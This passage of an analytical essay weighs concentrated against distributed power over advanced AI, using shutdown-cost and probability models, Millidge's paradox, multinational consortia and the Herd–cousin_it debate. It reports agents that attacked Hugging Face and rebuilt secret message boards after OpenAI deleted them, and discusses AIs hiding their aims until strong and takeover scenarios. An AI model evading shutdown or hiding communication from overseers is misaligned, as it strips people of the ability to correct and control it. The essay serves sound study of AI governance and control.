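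*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption. A serious accident or a strict law could interrupt it and give people time to take back some decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a direction of change but not its speed. They suggest measuring the change, for instance by tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and how many major corporate decisions they make.

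### When formal control stops being real

An owner who has delegated everything to an AI still has the formal power to switch it off. Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who nominally have control but can't exercise it in practice have lost it. There is rarely a clear moment when that happens, because exercising control usually requires greater sacrifices before it becomes impossible.

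Suppose a company's owner suspects that her AI is making harmful decisions. If she is right, leaving it on will cost her h. Shutting it down will cost her c, whether or not she is right. If p is the probability that she is right, shutting it down makes financial sense when

p > c / h

Let h be $100 million. While the AI handles only invoices, a shutdown might cost $1 million, so a suspicion just above 1 per cent is enough to justify it. Later, the AI also runs purchasing and pricing, and the staff who used to do this work have left. A shutdown now costs $60 million, so she needs to be more than 60 per cent sure. If the cost rises above $100 million, even certainty won't justify a shutdown, although her legal rights will be the same as they were at the start.

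The person in control of an AI also has to notice when something is wrong. Ten employees who can each check 50 decisions a day can review half of an AI's decisions if it makes 1,000 a day, but only 0.5 per cent if it makes 100,000. They could use another AI to pick out suspicious cases, but then they would depend on that AI's judgement. Kulveit and colleagues foresee the same problem in government, where reviewing one AI system's decisions may require more AI. Ball wants every high-stakes AI action to be traceable to a responsible person or to an organisation that people control. Victims would then know whom to sue, but the person responsible might still have no practical way to supervise the AI or do without it.

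An owner can lose control of an AI without the AI gaining it. Drivers who each choose their own route can cause a traffic jam that none of them chose and that gives none of them power over the others. Similarly, thousands of AI systems that followed their instructions could produce an economy nobody wanted. To say that the power belonged to the AIs, we would need evidence that they were steering events towards some outcome and that people who objected couldn't stop them.

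*Control Inversion*, discussed by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power and not grant it to the people who built them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates two questions that this view combines, whether AI systems will gain substantial power and whether humans would lose theirs. He mostly assumes that AI systems will gain power, but human loss doesn't automatically follow, because the total amount of power can grow. He also observes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from its citizens losing democratic control.

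### Who was in charge in 2026?

There was plenty of evidence in 2026 that owners can turn money into political influence. Meta is building a $50 billion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which will eventually cover about six square miles and should use seven times as much energy as New Orleans. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026), a column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, cites New York Times reporting that the project involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, with no public meeting before state officials announced the deal. Meta has also set up four political committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

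In Mann's terms, this is economic power becoming political power, and it didn't require superintelligence. It was also ordinary corporate lobbying, which often fails. Platformer reports that Meta's calls to build faster met an increasingly cool reception that summer, after the Trump administration had seen from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how much damage AI could do.

Few companies can compete at the scale of a $50 billion site. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, an essay of July 2026, points out that early computers became smaller and cheaper, whereas AI has so far improved by using more chips, data and electricity. The few organisations that can afford the largest systems might therefore capture all the value those systems produce. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them,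 and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. These companies have power over every developer, including the leader, and are themselves subject to their governments.

In August, OpenAI showed that a developer can still restrain its own AI. It announced that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety policy. The company slowed the release, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and promised to monitor all its agents. Platformer calls this the first time an AI company has publicly limited its own internal use of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had also restricted earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos, to selected cyber defenders.

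These restrictions are good evidence that the companies had real control, but not that they would use it however much they stood to lose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he hoped the delay wouldn't be too long, and OpenAI began releasing Astra the next month, so c in the shutdown formula was fairly small. OpenAI also decided when Astra was safe enough, under a policy it had written. The harder case is a company that finds it should switch off a model it relies on for most of its revenue or research.

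OpenAI had less control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. When OpenAI found and deleted their secret message boards, the agents built new ones. OpenAI always had the right to stop them, but its first attempt didn't work. Nobody had deployed these agents, which counts against the view that the risks of AI appear at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the test environment was badly isolated, and that least privilege and monitoring are meant to prevent such failures.

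The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the American Congress in July, would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models. In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, called on the American government to develop a way to slow AI development. Such a statement carries weight partly because the companies can't yet build their models without these employees. Automating AI research would weaken the employees' leverage before most other workers lost theirs.

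### Who should have the weights?

If the danger is that a few people will own all the best AI, an obvious answer is to give it to everyone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for this in his August 2026 manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks people and institutions with competing interests naturally keep each other in check, so the best course is "delivering superintelligence to everyone". Open-weight models are central to this plan.

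The Windows on Theory essay also concludes that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even an AI whose character has been well trained. Its author, who works on AI safety and takes the risks seriously, recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who helped turn computers from corporate mainframes into personal machines. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep AI in a few hands, because such policies concentrate power and create single points of failure.

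Platformer replies that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, even though developers can't yet reliably control the AI they have. It adds that his proposals closely match Meta's interests. He wants legal protection for distillation, which would let Meta train its models on competitors' work, and fewer restrictions on training data, an issue on which creators are suing the company. Zuckerberg can be self-interested and still be right, and the danger he identifies is real. But his claim that competing interests will balance each other assumes they are roughly equal in strength.

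A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the control that OpenAI used in August. OpenAI could hold Astra back because nobody else had a copy. When Altman wrote that he wanted to make Astra "generally available", he meant access to a service, which the company can change or withdraw. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it forever. That protects users from arbitrary decisions by the developer and from a government that pressures the developer, but no one can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

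People who use the same model can still have very unequal power, because running it costs money. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months, but even if they caught up, a company that spends $1 billion on computing power would get about a million times as much work out of the same model as someone who spends $1,000. For example, a resident of Richland Parish could ask an open-weight model to review Meta's next contract with the state, but Meta could use a million copies of a model to draft it.

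## Is concentrated or distributed power safer?

Whether one AI will end up in control is a different question from whether that would be good for people. Someone can expect one AI to take control and dread it. Many writers let one answer influence the other. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also advertises grants for decentralised technology, notes that people propose an extreme unipolar future because they consider it both more likely and safer. Sutton calls AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and concludes, in the same sentence, that we should embrace it with courage and pride. That doesn't follow from inevitability alone, since inevitable things such as old age can be bad.

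Millidge observes that most people assumed there would be a single winner when OpenAI was years ahead, and that more began to expect many AIs once other laboratories caught up. But a close race between laboratories could still end in either outcome.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein separate the question of how likely a single winner is from whether one would be safer. They spend most of their draft, including the Lag-Attack-Defence model, estimating the likelihood. They recommend measures to make a single winner less likely, but say that readers who think one would be safer should reverse those recommendations.

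Which outcome to aim for depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed, as well as on how good the outcome would be. Suppose a stable balance of power is worth 0.9, a single ruler 0.5 and a violent struggle 0.1, and that any failed attempt ends in a struggle. If attempts at balance succeed 30 per cent of the time, they are worth 0.34 on average. If attempts to install a single ruler succeed 80 per cent of the time, they are worth 0.42. A single ruler would then be the better target despite being the less desirable outcome, but only because a balance is so hard to achieve.

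### One AI or a hundred

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that every new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good future. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will almost certainly share human values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the large population because the friendly AIs could protect people, and people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

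This preference depends on how many friendly AIs people need. The table assumes 100 equally powerful AIs whose values are independent of each other.

| Friendly AIs needed, out of 100 | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

Suppose each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. A single AI is safe if it is friendly, while a group of a hundred is safe if it includes enough friendly AIs to protect people. About ten of the hundred will probably be friendly. If five are enough, a hundred AIs are far safer than one. If people need twenty, the single AI is about fifty times safer, because the chance that at least twenty of the hundred are friendly is only about 0.2 per cent.

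Independence is also doubtful. Developers use similar methods and data, so a flaw that makes one AI hostile could make all of them hostile. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that all hundred AIs turn out the same way, and a 20 per cent chance that their values are independent. The chance of having at least five friendly ones is then

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 0.28

One reader of the draft thought a mixed population of aligned and misaligned AIs unlikely, because researchers will either know how to align AIs by then or they won't. Developers could make the AIs' values more independent by building each one differently, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this would make it harder to align them all with one method.

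Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. With a 28 per cent chance of having enough friendly AIs, the hundred AIs are safer than a single one unless war has more than about a 64 per cent chance of killing everyone. But the risk of war returns every year, while people take the gamble on a single AI only once. If war had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, the hundred AIs would stop being the safer option after about a century. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a one-off gamble might be safer if conflict persisted, and call their preference for many AIs tentative.

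### Learning from failure, and cooperation

Millidge's main argument for having many AIs is that people could learn from mistakes. If a single AI takes over, its developers must have given it the right values on the first attempt. If no AI can take over, a badly designed one does limited damage, and developers can build the next one better. He points out that researchers in 2015 couldn't have aligned GPT-4 without seeing it or its precursors, because almost nobody foresaw what such models would be like. The alignment methods that now work reasonably well came from a few years of trial and error with earlier systems.

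He compares hostile AIs in such a world to criminals, who don't overrun a society in which most people cooperate. This works only if attacking isn't much easier than defending. People also have to notice the mistakes, and if an AI hid its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, developers would learn nothing from it before then.

Sutton made a moral and political case for distribution in his closing speech at the 2025 Upper Bound conference in Edmonton (video: Amii, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, 2025). According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he compared proposals to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals to controls on people, such as limits on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. He found the arguments for both "eerily similar" and thought fear was behind them. He proposed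 decentralised cooperation instead, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

In Singapore that June, he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world", NUS News reports. He warned that central authorities could become authoritarian or slow everything down. He wants to change the AIs' surroundings, rather than the AIs themselves, so that cooperating comes naturally to them.

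Sutton's warning about authorities is sound, but his alternative needs more support. He conceded in Edmonton that people are often bad at cooperating. Much of the cooperation they do manage relies on central authority. For example, strangers sign contracts partly because a court can enforce them. If the most intelligent agents gain resources and power, as Sutton predicts, people will have less and less to offer them in exchange, so AIs will need some reason other than profit to keep cooperating with people.

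### How many people should decide?

Power might also stay with people who control obedient AIs. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many such powerholders would lead to the best future, assuming some moral view is correct. Among the rare types of people it considers, "bodhisattvas" hold the right values and want to use most of their resources to do as much good as possible, while "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. Most other people are "easygoers", who might want the Milky Way to be full of flourishing people but don't care much about the rest of the universe, so bodhisattvas and rivals can buy distant resources from them cheaply.

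If N people hold power, and p and q are the shares of bodhisattvas and rivals in the population, the expected fraction of the possible value is

V = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person of either type holds power. Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything, for instance by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. The table uses 1 in 10,000 for both p and q, which is one of Forethought's examples, and an illustrative figure of 1 in 100,000 for the share of people who are destroyers.

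| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

Without destroyers, adding powerholders never makes the expected outcome worse, but the benefit levels off once there are enough to include the rare types. With destroyers, the best number of powerholders here is about 15,000. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, because the others could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

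A larger group can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a unit spent on a shared goal a thousandth as much as a unit spent on a private one. Nobody would fund the shared goal alone. But if 1,000 people agree to give one unit each, every giver gets 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 unit of value and breaks even. With more people, everyone gains. This requires a government or some other way to make and enforce a deal among thousands of people.

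Powerholders who disagree may also improve each other's values, whereas a lone dictator might be surrounded by people who depend on him and AIs that flatter him. Forethought expects the first ten to a hundred powerholders to provide most of the benefit of having equals who argue back.

Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, and guesses that the true figure is higher because its models leave out fairness and the kind of people who seize power. The inputs are very uncertain. Forethought's estimate of the share of bodhisattvas runs from one person in four to one in a million, and at the top of that range a dozen powerholders would almost certainly include one. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random, but fifty colleagues who staged a coup together would be far more alike. The more robust conclusion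 is that going from one ruler to thousands matters much more than going from a million to a billion. Forethought therefore considers it more important to prevent coups by small groups than to prevent broader concentration of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

### The danger of many hands

Competition among many AIs might erode good values, even if most of the AIs start with them, by favoring those that expand fastest. Millidge adds that values could also drift culturally as AIs keep revising their opinions while learning from each other. Even if the changes are random, nearly all of them lead away from human values, because there are many more ways to differ from those values than to match them. A single AI could drift too, but it could spend resources on people without falling behind competitors.

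Bostrom gives a different reason to fear many holders of power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his hypothetical examples is a way to make nuclear bombs at home from simple materials. Governments today couldn't stop everyone from secretly using such a method, and among billions of people a few would want to. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing such acts and at coordinating globally.

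Powerful AI could let a single holder cause a catastrophe, or could help people invent another technology that does. If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 0.001 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with a million.

Supporters of wide access reply that everyone else's technology improves along with the attacker's. Someone might design a virus at home, but another person's AI could design the cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. This is a good answer to many threats, but defenders have to succeed against every kind of weapon. If they had an independent 98 per cent chance of stopping each of twenty kinds, their chance of stopping all twenty would be only about two in three.

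Bostrom describes what reliable prevention might require, including surveillance so thorough that the authorities could stop almost anyone in the act. He has reservations about it because a government with that ability could also become a lasting tyranny. If wide access to AI makes such surveillance necessary, distributing AI might still concentrate power in very few hands.

### A ruler with nothing to fear

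Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2026 that putting one person in charge of an obedient superintelligence might be the least bad practical option. He thinks competition for power corrupts people, rather than power itself, and that past rulers never stopped competing because losing could mean death for them and their families. He argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and wouldn't need anyone's labour, so they would give up almost nothing by making everyone rich. Herd also thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that security, honest advice and centuries of reflection would make them better.

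Herd also argues that many of the deaths under dictators came from ignorance. His example is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that later production collapsed, and killed himself in disgrace. A superintelligent adviser could have predicted this. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one ruler at 90 to 99 per cent and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. But he stresses that he is unsure, and says everything he knows about Russian serfdom, one of his main historical examples, came from asking AI models.

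His opponent in the debate, who writes as cousin_it, replied that Leopold II treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. This is a strong example because the ruler's character was the same in both countries, but his subjects' ability to hold him to account differed greatly. Similarly, famines killed millions in India under British rule, and India has had none on that scale since independence.

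Herd replies that Leopold exploited people to get rubber, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone. That weakens the comparison, but people whose labour nobody needs aren't necessarily safe. The early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land. A ruler with the resources of entire galaxies might not want anyone's land, but could still force a religion or ideology on everybody, or prefer newly created beings to the existing population.

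No historical ruler has had both complete security and unlimited wealth, so history can't directly refute Herd's claim, but it does make his high probabilities hard to justify. Herd himself says competition for power makes people worse, and anyone who gains control of the first superintelligence will probably have come through the most intense competition ever. The ruler would also choose how the AI gives advice, and Cousin_it expects rulers to demand an AI that agrees with them, as they have always preferred advisers who do. Another participant compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish and never faces a difficulty unless they ask for one. Security might improve someone who wants to improve, but it would remove most of the pressure to improve from anyone who doesn't.

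### Millidge's paradox

Many safety measures make it harder for any AI to take over. For example, good computer security protects a laboratory from a hostile AI, and a close race gives the leader less time to act. Millidge points out that these measures would also stop a friendly AI, including one trying to disable dangerous rivals. Successful precautions could therefore leave the world with many AIs, some of them hostile, and none able to restrain the rest.

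A simple calculation shows when the precautions are worthwhile. Let v be the chance that the leading AI can take over, a the chance that it is friendly, and M the chance that people do well if no AI takes over. The chance of a good outcome is

v × a + (1 − v) × M

Reducing v helps if M is greater than a and does harm if M is smaller. If M is 0.28, as in the earlier example with correlated values, and a is 0.10, reducing v from 0.50 to 0.20 raises the chance of a good outcome from 19 to about 24 per cent. If alignment research had raised a to 0.80 with M still at 0.28, the same reduction would lower the chance of a good outcome from 54 to 38 per cent. The second case may not be realistic, because better alignment methods would probably make a world of many AIs safer too.

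The paradox also gives laboratories that are behind an argument for racing. Even if they have no hope of winning, staying close to the leader gives it less time to take over. But racing can lead developers to skip safety work, which lowers a and probably M. A follower that raced for this reason would have to be confident that it was restraining the leader more than it was making every AI more dangerous.

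The paradox is weaker if friendly AIs aren't the only possible source of restraint. A government can inspect a laboratory or shut down a dangerous project without letting any AI take over. The precautions would then block takeovers by every AI, and human institutions would provide the restraint.

### Between one holder and many

The most direct compromise is a single project that many countries control. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced general AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else and share the benefits. Companies could still develop narrow AI.

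Such a project would need a reliable way to detect secret rivals, probably by tracking large concentrations of chips. It would also need excellent security, because a thief or a rogue employee would find everything in one place. The hardest problem may be deciding who gives the orders. Suppose five members vote on each order, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified order and a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one.

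| Votes needed | Justified orders that pass | Abusive orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

A majority rule works well here because the members judge independently. It fails if three of the five share an interest in exploiting the other two, which is roughly what Stalin feared about the Baruch Plan. Giving every member a veto would protect the minority but could leave the project unable to act in an emergency.

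Governments might instead have an AI enforce their agreement. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new AI to uphold a treaty between the two countries. In the scenario's darker ending, both of the original AIs are hostile, and the treaty serves them rather than the people who celebrate it. The countries would need a way to check the enforcer without relying on the AIs that designed it.

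Another approach leaves most AI widely available and puts only a few dangerous capabilities under central control. A participant in Herd's debate pointed out that AI companies already do something like this when they sell access to strong models that refuse to help with nuclear or biological weapons. The participant wanted voters to have more say over the restrictions, and wanted it to be much harder for a company, a group of hackers or a head of state to seize the system.

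Restricting only the dangerous capabilities requires separating them from the useful ones. That is difficult in biology, where the knowledge that helps people design a vaccine can also help them make a virus more dangerous. Controlling a physical step may be easier. For instance, many companies that make synthetic DNA check orders against the sequences of known pathogens. But weapons that need no rare materials or special equipment would get past such controls, and a general AI without a forbidden skill might be able to learn it. The restrictions would also have to cover open-weight models before release, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

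Whoever enforces the restrictions would still have the forbidden capabilities, or at least AI strong enough to stop others from using them. Herd doubts that weaker AIs could restrain the enforcer, because the enforcer could use the same strength against them. Dividing the job might help. One body could operate the AI, another could approve its use, and courts in several countries could review the decisions, although each extra approval would slow the response to an attack.

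Herd and cousin_it disagree less about the near future than their debate suggests. Both would prefer not to build superintelligence now, or to build one with good values of its own instead of one that obeys its owner. Herd also thinks that wide access to today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer, and would restrict only AI that can invent new weapons or build much stronger AI. A policy that began with wide access and tightened later would need tests that detect those abilities before release, and someone to decide when a model has them. Herd expects the leaders of the AI race, probably including the American president, to make that decision, and they have the most to gain from concentrated power.
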